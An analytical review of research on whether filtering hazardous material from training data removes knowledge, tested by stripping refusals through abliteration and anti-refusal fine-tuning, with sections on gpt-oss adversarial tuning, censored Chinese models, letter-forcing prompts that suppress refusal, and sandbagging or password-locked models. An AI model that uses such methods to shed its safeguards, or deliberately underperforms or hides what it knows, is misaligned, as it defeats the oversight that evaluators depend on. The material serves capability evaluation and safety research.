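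Models that write out their reasoning before answering add another source of variation. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) had four such models produce several chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, and several answers from each chain. For some requests, the model refused or answered fully depending on which reasoning it produced. When they held the reasoning constant, the outcome varied much less. A tester therefore has to count refusals over repeated runs, preferably on the exam's own questions, before attributing wrong answers to missing knowledge.

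### Damage from the edit

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested their four models before and after abliteration on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning tasks, none of which involves refusing. Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5 to 30% of their original value. In some cases the models' reasoning turned into endless loops or gibberish, and in the worst case about 40% of attempts never reached an answer.

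Losses of that size could be mistaken for the effect of filtering. On the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept after screening, their unfiltered model scored 43.2% and their strongly filtered model scored 34.7%. If an edit lowered the unfiltered model's score by a fifth, to 34.6%, that model would appear never to have learned the material.

A loss that large on WMDP is probably unusual, because long chains of reasoning break more easily than recall. When Wuhrmann and colleagues abliterated Llama 3.3, its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell by only 0.7 points from 81.3%. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points. A good MMLU score after the edit suggests that the model kept its general knowledge, but doesn't guarantee that the edit left everything else intact.

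Checks on a model's internal activity can also miss damage. In the three models that Reblitz-Richardson edited, a simple classifier could pick out moral content from the activations with 100% accuracy both before and after the edit, but a score that stays at 100% cannot show small losses. Llama judged 36 of 48 moral scenarios correctly before the edit and only 29 after it, while random changes of the same size made almost no difference. A weaker version of the edit had already lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points while it still refused 90% of harmful requests, so in this model the edit can damage moral judgment before it removes most refusals.

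Some side effects change how an answer sounds. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had ordinary and abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model predict whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. The ordinary versions never refused this task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to argue against their own predictions. In Qwen, the rate fell from 3.5 per hundred words to 1.3. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The finding about words of doubt is less secure because Fafuła finalized the word list after the experiment.

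If removing refusals also makes a filtered model hedge less, its answers on a biology exam could be harder to grade, because it may state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. The tester also can't use the model's expressed confidence to tell whether it is recalling an answer or making one up, because the edit may have raised or lowered that confidence.

When testers download a model that someone else has abliterated, problems unrelated to removing refusals could lower an exam score. Fafuła found that one such model came with outdated formatting instructions that garbled part of every prompt, and had to discard and repeat that run. In an earlier pilot, the ordinary and edited models had been compressed with different software. At least one of five repeated predictions differed from the others in 45% of the pilot's cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the clean experiment.

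### Badly put questions and answers that hold back

The form of a question can hide knowledge even after refusals are gone. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, for example, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took WMDP questions that Qwen3-8B could answer correctly when told to reply with only a letter. When they showed it the same questions and options without that instruction, it usually didn't begin its reply with a letter. An automatic grader looking for one would have scored the model as not knowing the answers.

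If a model's score on WMDP drops when the answer options are removed, the cause may be refusals, poor recall or the new wording. Many WMDP questions refer to their options, so Epifantsev and colleagues had to reword 830 of the 3,668 before removing the options. The model must then produce the answer instead of recognising it, which Calderon and colleagues found much harder for some facts.

A model can also withhold information without refusing, which is harder to detect. In the Swiss court study, the model was given the whole passage, so its omissions were not due to ignorance. One of the language models used to grade the summaries flagged softened or missing explicit details in 12.3% of Llama 3.3's summaries before abliteration and 3.7% after. Wuhrmann and colleagues treat these figures with caution, because graders often disagreed about what counted as softening and the summaries differed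 in length. But when they read some of the summaries themselves, they also found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence that the edited model kept.

Abliteration therefore seems to have reduced this kind of withholding along with the refusals, but not all cautious behaviour. Llama's refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, while the share of answers with a warning attached fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. A warning doesn't lower an exam score if the answer is also given, but an omission does, and a tester who counts only explicit refusals will miss it. These results are not evidence about models trained to give wrong answers on purpose.

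### Demanding a letter

It is worth checking whether a test triggers refusals before removing them. Epifantsev and colleagues gave the WMDP questions to Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters, in the usual multiple-choice form and as open questions. They asked Llama each open question ten times and Qwen eight times. Llama refused 10.1% of the time and Qwen 1.3%. When given answer options and told to reply with only a letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions they mostly refused in open form.

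The two models also answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest. Their refusals therefore didn't indicate missing knowledge, since they gave the facts when the format changed. The test is designed to detect this pattern, and the researchers produced it without editing the models.

The instruction to answer with a single letter mattered more than the listed options. Epifantsev and colleagues measured Llama's tendency to refuse by the probability that its reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. On questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, this probability was still about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options, and it fell to about 0.05 when the prompt also demanded a single letter. The wording of the demand and its position in the prompt made little difference.

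They explain this as a competition inside the model, which chooses a letter quickly, before the slower tendency to refuse can build up. To test this, they disabled ten of the components that contributed most to Llama's choice of letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen components had little effect. But refusals returned only slightly in Llama and did not return in Qwen, so the evidence for this explanation comes mainly from one small model.

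When Epifantsev and colleagues suppressed Llama's refusal direction, the model became less likely to refuse open questions, but its letter choices on multiple-choice questions stayed essentially the same. This is the most useful result for judging a filter, because removing refusals can't add much to a score that refusals weren't lowering. A low score on multiple-choice WMDP questions is evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. If the score stays low after the edit, that adds almost no further evidence, because the edit would probably have left the score unchanged with or without a filter.

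This doesn't hold for every model, since Claude Opus 4.6 refused too many WMDP-Bio questions for Meta to report a score. A tester can check for refusals by counting the replies that aren't answer letters. When O'Brien and colleagues had the model rate each answer separately, it couldn't refuse, because they read its choice from the probabilities instead of having it write a reply.

Removing refusals can improve a model's answers more when it must write them in its own words, as it would for someone planning to misuse it. The possible gain depends on how often the model refuses. If every refused answer became correct, Llama's score on the open questions would rise by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen's by 1.3. Many models refuse nearly all requests that sound more dangerous than exam questions, so the gain on those requests could be far larger.

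Free-form answers are also harder to grade for knowledge. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a standard grading program to measure whether refusal removal had worked. The program checks whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. A high score shows that the model has stopped refusing, but a specific and convincing answer can be false, so the tester still has to check the facts against a reliable source.

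### Refusing without knowing

A model doesn't need to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical chatbots, removing medical words from the training data roughly doubled how often a chatbot declined health questions.

This result depended on the filtering method. With loss masking, which leaves the medical words in as context, the chatbot declined slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The vocabulary was still in its training text, so medical questions may have been less unfamiliar to it. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training on a filtered subject only requires the model to distinguish the kind of text it has trained on from the kind it hasn't.

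A further experiment supports this. Simple classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations could tell medical text from other text almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model's activations, but they were worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A model can refuse as long as it recognises that the subject is medicine, even if it is poor at telling the branches of medicine apart.

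Removing a filtered model's refusals may not immediately show whether it has the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove, because filtered models can give fluent but false answers, as Rathi and Radford's chatbots did. If a developer had trained such a model to refuse and a tester then removed the refusals, the model could answer fluently on the forbidden subject and appear to have been hiding what it knew. The tester would have to check the answers to find that the model lacked the knowledge.

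## Refusal removal tried on models with filtered training data

The most direct check on refusal removal as a test would compare a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. Researchers would train both to refuse, remove the refusals, and score both on the subject the filter targeted. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a study. O'Brien and colleagues never trained their paired models to refuse. Rathi and Radford taught their filtered chatbots to decline health questions but did not remove the refusals. The closest published case is OpenAI's August 2025 study of its open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered the training data, taught the model to refuse, removed the refusals and graded the answers, but it had no matching unfiltered model for comparison.

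### A score of 0

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much harm someone could do with gpt-oss. Anyone can download the weights and train the model further, so they tested altered versions as well as the one OpenAI planned to release. They studied the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has 117 billion parameters. OpenAI had filtered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of its pretraining data, using filters first used for GPT-4o. It had also cut the text from several biology-related datasets by about half.

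Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on four biology tests. gpt-oss often refused on only one, Gryphon Free Response, which consists of long-form questions about creating biological threats. A language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The safety-trained gpt-oss refused every question and scored 0. The researchers put the human expert score at roughly 20%.

One of the two altered versions had only anti-refusal training, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and could leave the model's scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, intact. The other was also trained on biology and on using a web browser, and by the end it scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response.

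The later score shows that the earlier 0 came from refusals, so treating the 0 as a measure of knowledge would have made the data filter look highly effective. The filter may still have removed some knowledge, since a model can pass 20% and still miss most of what the rubrics ask for.

### Compliance, extra training and browsing

Unlike the released version, the version that surpassed the experts complied with requests, had been trained on more biology, and had been trained to look things up. Only the change in compliance bears directly on whether refusals were hiding knowledge.

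Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. They are more specific in their discussion of cybersecurity, where they credit most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, leaving a fairly small share for the extra biology. They include the version with only anti-refusal training in their charts, but they do not divide the gain on Gryphon Free Response among the causes in the text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that all the gpt-oss versions trained to comply seemed able to put together the kind of information needed for this test. Compliance therefore probably accounts for much of the rise from 0, though how much is unclear.

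The cybersecurity results fit the view that compliance and browsing accounted for most of the gain in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused on the security tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Browsing helped little, because the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%. Further training on security problems brought only a slight gain on the hardest competition problems, within the margin of error. This is only a partial check, though, because the tests require long sequences of actions, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that have little to do with knowledge of security.

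Browsing is the biggest complication in using these results to judge the data filter. In the model card's version of the long-form test, OpenAI let gpt-oss browse when tested both before and after the adversarial training, so a correct answer may have come from a web page the model had just read. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did well when given the relevant passage, so gpt-oss could have lacked a fact and still answered correctly. On some other tests, OpenAI blocked websites that might contain the answers, but a model could still look up background facts elsewhere. Allowing browsing suited the study's purpose, which was to estimate what an attacker with web access could achieve, but it makes the high score poor evidence of what gpt-oss had stored in its weights.

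The extra biology training causes a similar problem because it included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so this version's score on that exam can't be used to measure what it knew from pretraining. Correct answers on neighbouring subjects are also suspect, since the model may have learned them in the extra training. A better test of the filter would be to score the version with only anti-refusal training, without a browser.

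METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noticed the problem when it reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release. It asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the training, and to state which failures came from refusing and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded with graphs that included the version with only anti-refusal training, and with details of how it had trained that version. METR counted the request as implemented. The graphs show how much a total score changes once the refusals are gone. Sorting the individual failures, as METR had asked, would also show whether the questions the model used to refuse were the ones it got wrong afterwards, which a total score can't show.

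### Tests with few refusals

On the other three biology tests, gpt-oss seldom refused, so its scores are evidence about the filter even without refusal removal. One of these tests, TroubleshootingBench, asks about laboratory protocols that PhD scientists wrote from their own work and that aren't available online. Wallace and colleagues gave 52 of its questions to the models and to 12 experts. Both the original gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version did significantly better than the competing open-weight models.

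External tests gave similar results. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more sets of questions, including one on knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, a stronger OpenAI model, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. The model card also reports that every model OpenAI tested on a set of virology troubleshooting questions beat the average human score of 40%.

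These results don't suggest that the model lacks much biology knowledge. If the filter had removed virology as thoroughly as the one in *Deep Ignorance* did, we would expect a weak score on virology troubleshooting, at least without browsing. But much of the material tested concerns practical laboratory work, while OpenAI aimed its filter at hazardous knowledge. The filter may have removed the rarer and more dangerous facts and left the rest of the subject intact.

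The low scores are just as hard to interpret. On ProtocolQA, a test of identifying what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure, the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even after training on material made for this purpose. The model hardly refused on this test, so refusals can't explain the result. Filtering may not explain it either, since all the other models in OpenAI's comparison, including o3, also scored below the baseline.

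Wallace and colleagues also ran the model several times on each multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores. If the model had known the answers but recalled them only on some attempts, voting should have helped wherever the right answer came up most often. The remaining errors therefore look systematic. Missing knowledge would produce such errors, but so would misreading the same question every time.

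### Half the biology data

The study's only direct evidence about the training data is a comparison with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss so that refusals would not distort the results. The two models did about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics. If the cut had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology. It didn't, so they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

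Halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it. Suppose that a fact appears in $n$ documents and that a developer discards half of all documents at random. The probability that the fact disappears entirely is then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ documents gone}) = 2^{-n}.$$

If OpenAI removed half of the documents at random, half of the facts that appear in a single document were lost, but only about 3% of those that appear in five. OpenAI may instead have kept every document and trained the model on each one half as often, in which case no facts were lost. Wallace and colleagues don't specify which.

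In Rathi and Radford's experiments with medicine, document filtering was equivalent to cutting training compute to 1/30. If halving the text on a subject is roughly like halving the compute used to train on it, the equivalent for gpt-oss is a cut to 1/2. An effect that small would be hard to see on a test with a few dozen questions.

OpenAI's weapons filter removed material outright, but the comparison may not measure how well it worked. Wallace and colleagues mention only one difference in the models' data, the halving. OpenAI had already used the filter for GPT-4o, which is older than o4-mini, so it may well have applied it to o4-mini too. Both models would then lack the same documents, and their scores would match however well the filter worked.

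The two models also differ in ways unrelated to biology data. Without browsing, gpt-oss answered 16.8% of SimpleQA's roughly 4,000 short factual questions correctly, against 23.4% for o4-mini. On a test of facts about people, the figures were 29.8% and 35.6%. OpenAI expected this, because smaller models know less about the world. But gpt-oss did clearly better than o4-mini in realistic conversations about health. Because other factors cause differences this large in both directions, the data cut could have lowered gpt-oss's biology score by several points even though the two models scored equally. Both models could also browse in the model card's long-form test, which could have masked a further loss.

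Wallace and colleagues call this result a sign that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and say that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss further on biology text for the same reason. But they list as a limitation that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning, and that restoring the documents removed by the weapons filter could improve the model's abilities more than their own training did. Both remarks can be true, because ordinary biology text may add little to a model already trained on a great deal of it, while the removed documents could contain facts found nowhere else. They did not test the effect of restoring those documents, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the filter kept out anything important.

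Only *Deep Ignorance* compared otherwise identical models with and without the filtered documents, so it is misleading to treat gpt-oss as a failure of data filtering and *Deep Ignorance* as a success.

### Counting refusals after abliteration

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, October 2025) came closer to a controlled comparison of training data, but it measured refusals, not knowledge. It used models from Safety Pretraining, a project in which Maini and colleagues tried to build safety into pretraining instead of adding it afterwards. The models all have 1.7 billion parameters and differ mainly in how their developers treated unsafe text.

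Agnihotri and colleagues tested six model variants that differed in their training data, along with four widely used open-weight models. One variant was trained on the raw data, and another only on text that a classifier rated as safe. Further variants added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, tags that marked harmful content, or examples of refusing. The full recipe combined all of these methods. The researchers made an abliterated copy of each model, which gave them 20 systems. They gave every system 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and had ChatGPT-5 label each reply as a refusal or not.

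The model trained with the full recipe resisted abliteration best, refusing most of the harmful prompts both before and after. The variant with safe text and rewritten passages initially refused more harmful prompts than any other, but abliteration removed many of those refusals. The variants with only raw data or only safe text also lost refusals. Among the four other models, Llama 3.3 lost a great many refusals and Qwen3 lost none. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining several measures spreads the signals of danger more widely through the model's activations, which makes them harder to remove by suppressing a single direction.

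The labels don't show whether the full recipe left the model ignorant, because they record only whether the model declined. A reply labeled as compliance may be accurate, wrong or gibberish, and a refusal gets the same label whether or not the model could have answered. A small model that knows almost nothing about a dangerous subject can comply with every request about it. The recipe also isn't designed to keep the model ignorant, since an unsafe passage rewritten as a cautionary tale can keep most of its facts.

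Refusals that survive abliteration make it harder to test a data filter, because they leave the tester fewer answers to grade. If a developer combined a strong filter with training that helps refusals withstand abliteration, the edited model would keep declining, and the tester would learn as little about its knowledge as before the edit.

The samples are also small. With 50 harmful prompts, a model that would refuse half of all such requests could easily refuse anywhere from 36% to 64% of the sample by chance. The measured change in each model is somewhat more reliable because the study used the same prompts before and after the edit. But the study has only one model for each recipe, so it cannot show how much the results would vary between training runs of the same recipe.

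To check the labels, two people read the replies of all 20 systems to ten of the prompts. They agreed in 195 of 200 cases, and ChatGPT-5's labels had a correlation of about 0.98 with theirs. Other ways of counting refusals did much worse. A program that searched for typical phrases counted too many, because it treated a disclaimer before a useful answer as a refusal. Small language models often missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help. Models were also unreliable judges of their own kind, and SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not. Anyone who relies on such a count could wrongly conclude that refusals are gone and that the remaining failures must be due to ignorance.

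O'Brien and colleagues scored knowledge after altering activations in their paired biology models. These models had no refusals to remove, so the researchers searched for a change to the activations that would make a model answer biology questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even with the filtered models, but not when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the change made the models better at multiple choice in general, without bringing out any knowledge of biology. So a higher exam score after a change to the activations isn't always a sign of suppressed knowledge, especially if the change was designed to raise scores. This is less of a worry with ordinary abliteration, which targets refusals, but rating the answers separately is still a useful check.

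### Facts and behaviour

Developers use "filtering harmful content" to mean different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of personal data and not-safe-for-work material, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Removing Beam's refusals is unlikely to reveal a gap in its knowledge of virology, because the filtering described in the report did not target virology.

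Maini and colleagues also filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, as did another group led by Li. Both groups found that, after safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both proposed that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, which Li's group summed up as "Bad data may lead to good models". If that were true in general, filtering would be a doubtful safeguard against weapons knowledge too.

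O'Brien and colleagues accept the idea for behaviour but not for facts, because they suspect that only facts depend on precise information from a small number of documents. A model can form an insult from words found throughout its training data, and it can learn to comply from any text in which someone answers a question.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the behaviour of two of the Safety Pretraining models, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and one on unfiltered data. Both models had been instruction-tuned and did about equally well on general tests. The researchers tried to make them comply with harmful requests in several ways, including further training and prompts containing examples of compliance. They then measured success on 250 requests that they had not used in the attacks.

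The filtered model resisted further training only slightly better than the unfiltered one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples, as we would expect if exposure to harmful text had helped the unfiltered model resist them. Circuit-breaking protected both models well, but training them to comply with incompetent answers did little to protect them.

By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues showed each of the paired biology models 16 biology questions with answers before asking new ones, and the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. The examples could show a model what kind of answer to give, but could not supply facts it had never learned.

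This contrast supports the distinction, though not conclusively. The behavioural test used only one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way. Besides their targets, the two experiments differed in their filters, model sizes and scoring methods. In the behavioural test, GPT-4o graded both whether a model tried to comply and whether it succeeded. This is better than counting refusals, but because the grade combines willingness with competence, it can't show which one the filter changed.

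Rathi and Radford point to a related difference in refusal training. Their filtered chatbots could learn to decline health questions because the subject was unfamiliar, but toxic text is harder to recognise this way. After toxic text is filtered out, the training data still contains most of the same words in harmless contexts, so the filter may remove the examples a model needs to tell abuse from ordinary speech.

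The developer's reason for filtering the data also affects what refusal removal can measure. If the aim was to make the model less willing to do harm, counting refusals before and after the edit is a reasonable test, because it measures compliance. If the aim was to keep out facts, the model has to comply before anyone can test it, and the test is whether its answers are right. Agnihotri and colleagues' refusal counts are useful for judging the first kind of filter but nearly useless for judging the second.

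### Refusal as an exception

In a 2026 experiment, Rosser and Lee removed examples from OLMo-3's fine-tuning data. Their results, described in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, suggest that refusal is an unusual kind of behaviour and show how refusals get into a model. Because they didn't remove examples from the pretraining data, the experiment doesn't show what a pretraining filter does to knowledge.

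Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviors it seemed to acquire, such as using bold type, giving both sides of an argument, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they used several methods to rank the examples most likely to have caused it. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model from the same starting point, and compared it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

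Refusal was the only habit that clearly weakened. For most habits, removing carefully chosen training examples worked hardly better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases about feelings being valid, yet removing the 10% that seemed most responsible did not make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting the bold type from the training examples did not stop the model from using it either.

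Poor methods for finding the right examples are an unlikely explanation. Rosser and Lee tried the same methods on a mixture of 6,000 harmless conversations and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which was known to make models misbehave more widely. The best method used another language model to read each example. It removed nearly all the risky advice, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to zero. Removing half of the mixture at random left the rate at 13.9%.

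They think the other habits were mostly in the model before fine-tuning. OLMo-3 goes through an intermediate training stage that already includes conversations with an assistant, and almost any fine-tuning may be enough to bring out the whole character. When they trained the model on coding problems alone, it still picked up most of the habits, though some were weaker. It did not refuse more often than before, but refusals appeared when they added back the examples their methods had linked to refusing.

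This agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that post-training created most of the refusal signal inside OLMo-3. Refusing in this model seems to depend on a limited set of examples that arrive late in training, after the model has learned most of its facts, so someone could plausibly remove the refusals and leave the facts in place. However, Rosser and Lee measured only behaviour, on 100 questions for each habit, and their quickly trained model was a much less consistent assistant than the published OLMo-3.

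## Tests on models known to hide what they know

A low score after refusal removal is evidence of missing knowledge only if the test would bring out the knowledge in a model that had it. It therefore makes sense to first try the test on models that have the knowledge but don't show it. The share of stored facts that the test fails to bring out in these models is an estimate of $P(W \mid S)$, the chance of a wrong answer when the model has the fact.

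Researchers have run these tests on models that Chinese developers trained to avoid or misstate certain political facts, and on models that several research groups trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password.

### Political facts in Chinese models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how models from China and elsewhere answer 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused much more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors, and the gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions. This doesn't show that the Chinese models know the facts, because censorship also affects what people in China can publish. A model trained largely on Chinese web pages might have learned nothing about some events, much as if someone had filtered its training data.

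*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence that the knowledge was there. It studies two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with about 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models usually answered falsely but occasionally gave the true account, with details that would be hard to guess. Several methods then brought out many more facts. None used text about the censored topics, so they can't have taught the models the answers. Some of the training examples came from Western models, but examples that the censored models wrote themselves generally worked better.

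The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the larger model graded its answers as if another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, the figures were 90% and 6%. Spotting a falsehood takes less knowledge than stating the fact, so this is only supporting evidence. Together, the results make it very likely that the models hold most of the facts, though not necessarily all of them.

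To build the test, Casademunt and colleagues had a language model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The larger Qwen model answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They made the answer key by having GPT-4.1 mini answer every question 20 times and including each fact that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed. This produced more than 1,500 facts. Each tested model then answered every question ten times, and a language model checked which facts each answer stated or contradicted.

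Casademunt and colleagues chose their questions in a way that makes the test hard for refusal removal. They scored a refusal as halfway accurate and a false answer as inaccurate, so the selection favoured questions that Qwen answers falsely over those it always refuses. They expect that abliteration would easily beat the other methods on questions that the models always refuse.

### Refusing and asserting a falsehood

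For abliteration, Casademunt and colleagues used edited copies of the two models published by someone else, with light fine-tuning to repair damage from the edit. They compared these with models they had fine-tuned on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. In the last column of the table, a fact counts as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it over ten answers.

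| Model | Refusals | Answers with a falsehood | Facts recovered in ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Qwen3, original | 17.6% | 45.4% | 26.5% |
| Smaller Qwen3, abliterated | 0.6% | 57.8% | 42.5% |
| Smaller Qwen3, honesty training | 0.9% | 37.0% | 73.2% |
| Larger Qwen3, original | 6.4% | 36.6% | 68.8% |
| Larger Qwen3, abliterated | 0.8% | 23.4% | 85.7% |
| Larger Qwen3, honesty training | 4.1% | 32.9% | 77.3% |

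Abliteration ended nearly all the smaller model's refusals but did not make its answers much more truthful. The share of its responses containing a falsehood rose by 12 points, probably mostly because it now answered questions it used to decline. Excluding refusals, the share rose from 55% to 58%.

The larger model did become more truthful. With refusals again excluded, the share of its answers containing a falsehood fell from 39% to 24%. Casademunt and colleagues had suspected that abliteration might make a model treat every sensitive question as harmless. That would fit the larger model's result but not the smaller model's. They suggest the smaller model may be more heavily censored or less capable. The repair training could also have contributed to the larger model's improvement, because they found that even fine-tuning on ordinary chat data could make answers more truthful.

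These figures give a rough minimum for how much hidden knowledge abliteration misses. Honesty training recovered 73.2% of the facts from the smaller model, so the model must hold about that many. Abliteration recovered 42.5%. Even if all of those were among the facts that honesty training recovered, abliteration missed

$$\frac{73.2 - 42.5}{73.2} \approx 0.42$$

of the facts that honesty training had shown the model to hold. The true share may be higher, since honesty training probably missed some facts too. At a miss rate of 42%, failing to produce a fact in ten attempts multiplies the odds that the fact is absent by at most 2.4.

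In the larger model, no method recovered noticeably more than abliteration did, so the same calculation gives a minimum miss rate near zero, compared with 42% for the smaller model. The minimum differed this much even though both models belong to the same family and answered the same questions, so an auditor can't assume that a miss rate measured on one model holds for another.

Plain questions can miss even more. Over ten answers, DeepSeek-R1 gave only 26% of the facts, but it gave 92% when Casademunt and colleagues used a method that changes only the text given to the model. Plain questions missed at least 72% of what the model could be made to state. MiniMax-M2.5 went from 41% to 92% and Qwen3.5 from 40% to 81%. The researchers did not try abliteration on these three models because of their size. None of their methods completely stopped any model from making false statements.

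Some of the falsehoods may date from before post-training. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not gone through the usual post-training, on 31 politically sensitive facts. For each fact, Sanchez compared the probability the model assigned to a true statement with those it assigned to false ones. The true statement was more probable for eight of the nine neutrally framed facts but for only one of the five provocative ones.

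Sanchez takes this to mean that the model knows the facts and suppresses them when the framing is provocative. But the statements also differ in content. The neutral one about Tiananmen concerns the use of troops against protesters, while the provocative one concerns later censorship of the subject. The model may have read less about the censorship, or more text denying it. If a model did learn falsehoods from its pretraining text, there would be no reason to expect it to state the truth once its refusals were removed. Sanchez also trained a small correction on 15 of the facts, after which the models preferred the truth for 11 to 39% of the 16 held-out facts, depending on the model and the type of correction. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the uncorrected 8-billion-parameter model's success rate as 45% on all 31 facts and as 6.5% on the held-out ones.

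### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester can examine both. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. In early 2025 they asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic, and compared its reasoning with its final answer.

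R1 gave no answer on only 12 topics. On another 72, about 11%, its reasoning mentioned at least one keyword from the topic but its answer mentioned none. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. Counting only outright refusals would have put the censorship at 2% and missed the evasions on the other 72 topics. Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, to see what answer it would normally lead to. R1's own answers often left out words that V3's included, such as "transparency", "objective" and "government".

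This is better evidence of evasion than of knowledge. The keywords came from the question, so a model can repeat them in its reasoning without recalling any facts about the event. On historical topics, about a quarter of the questions triggered censorship, yet R1's answers stayed close to what its reasoning implied. Qiu and colleagues suggest the reasoning itself may have strayed from the question, and they can't rule out filtering or bias in the training data as the cause.

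An auditor of filtered biology data would have the same difficulty. If a correct fact appears in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, the model knows the fact, provided the question didn't supply it. If the fact appears in neither, the model may never have learned it or may be withholding it in both places. The auditor also needs to know where a refusal comes from. In Qiu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's online service blocked four of the requests, which doesn't show what the model's weights contain.

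### Models that need a password

A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) distinguish sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal for safety reasons. A sandbagging model gives an answer, so there may be no refusal to remove.

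In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can measure the hidden ability by testing the model with the password, then try to recover it without the password and see how much they miss. They can't make such an exact comparison with the censored Qwen models, because nobody knows all the facts those models hold.

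Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few correct examples often recovered most of the hidden ability. One example was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, but MMLU, the general exam, took a few hundred. They suggest that multiple-choice answers give the model less to learn from and are easier to memorise. WMDP is also multiple-choice, so an auditor who tried a handful of examples and saw no gain could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was absent. Poor examples recovered less of the ability, no matter how many the researchers used.

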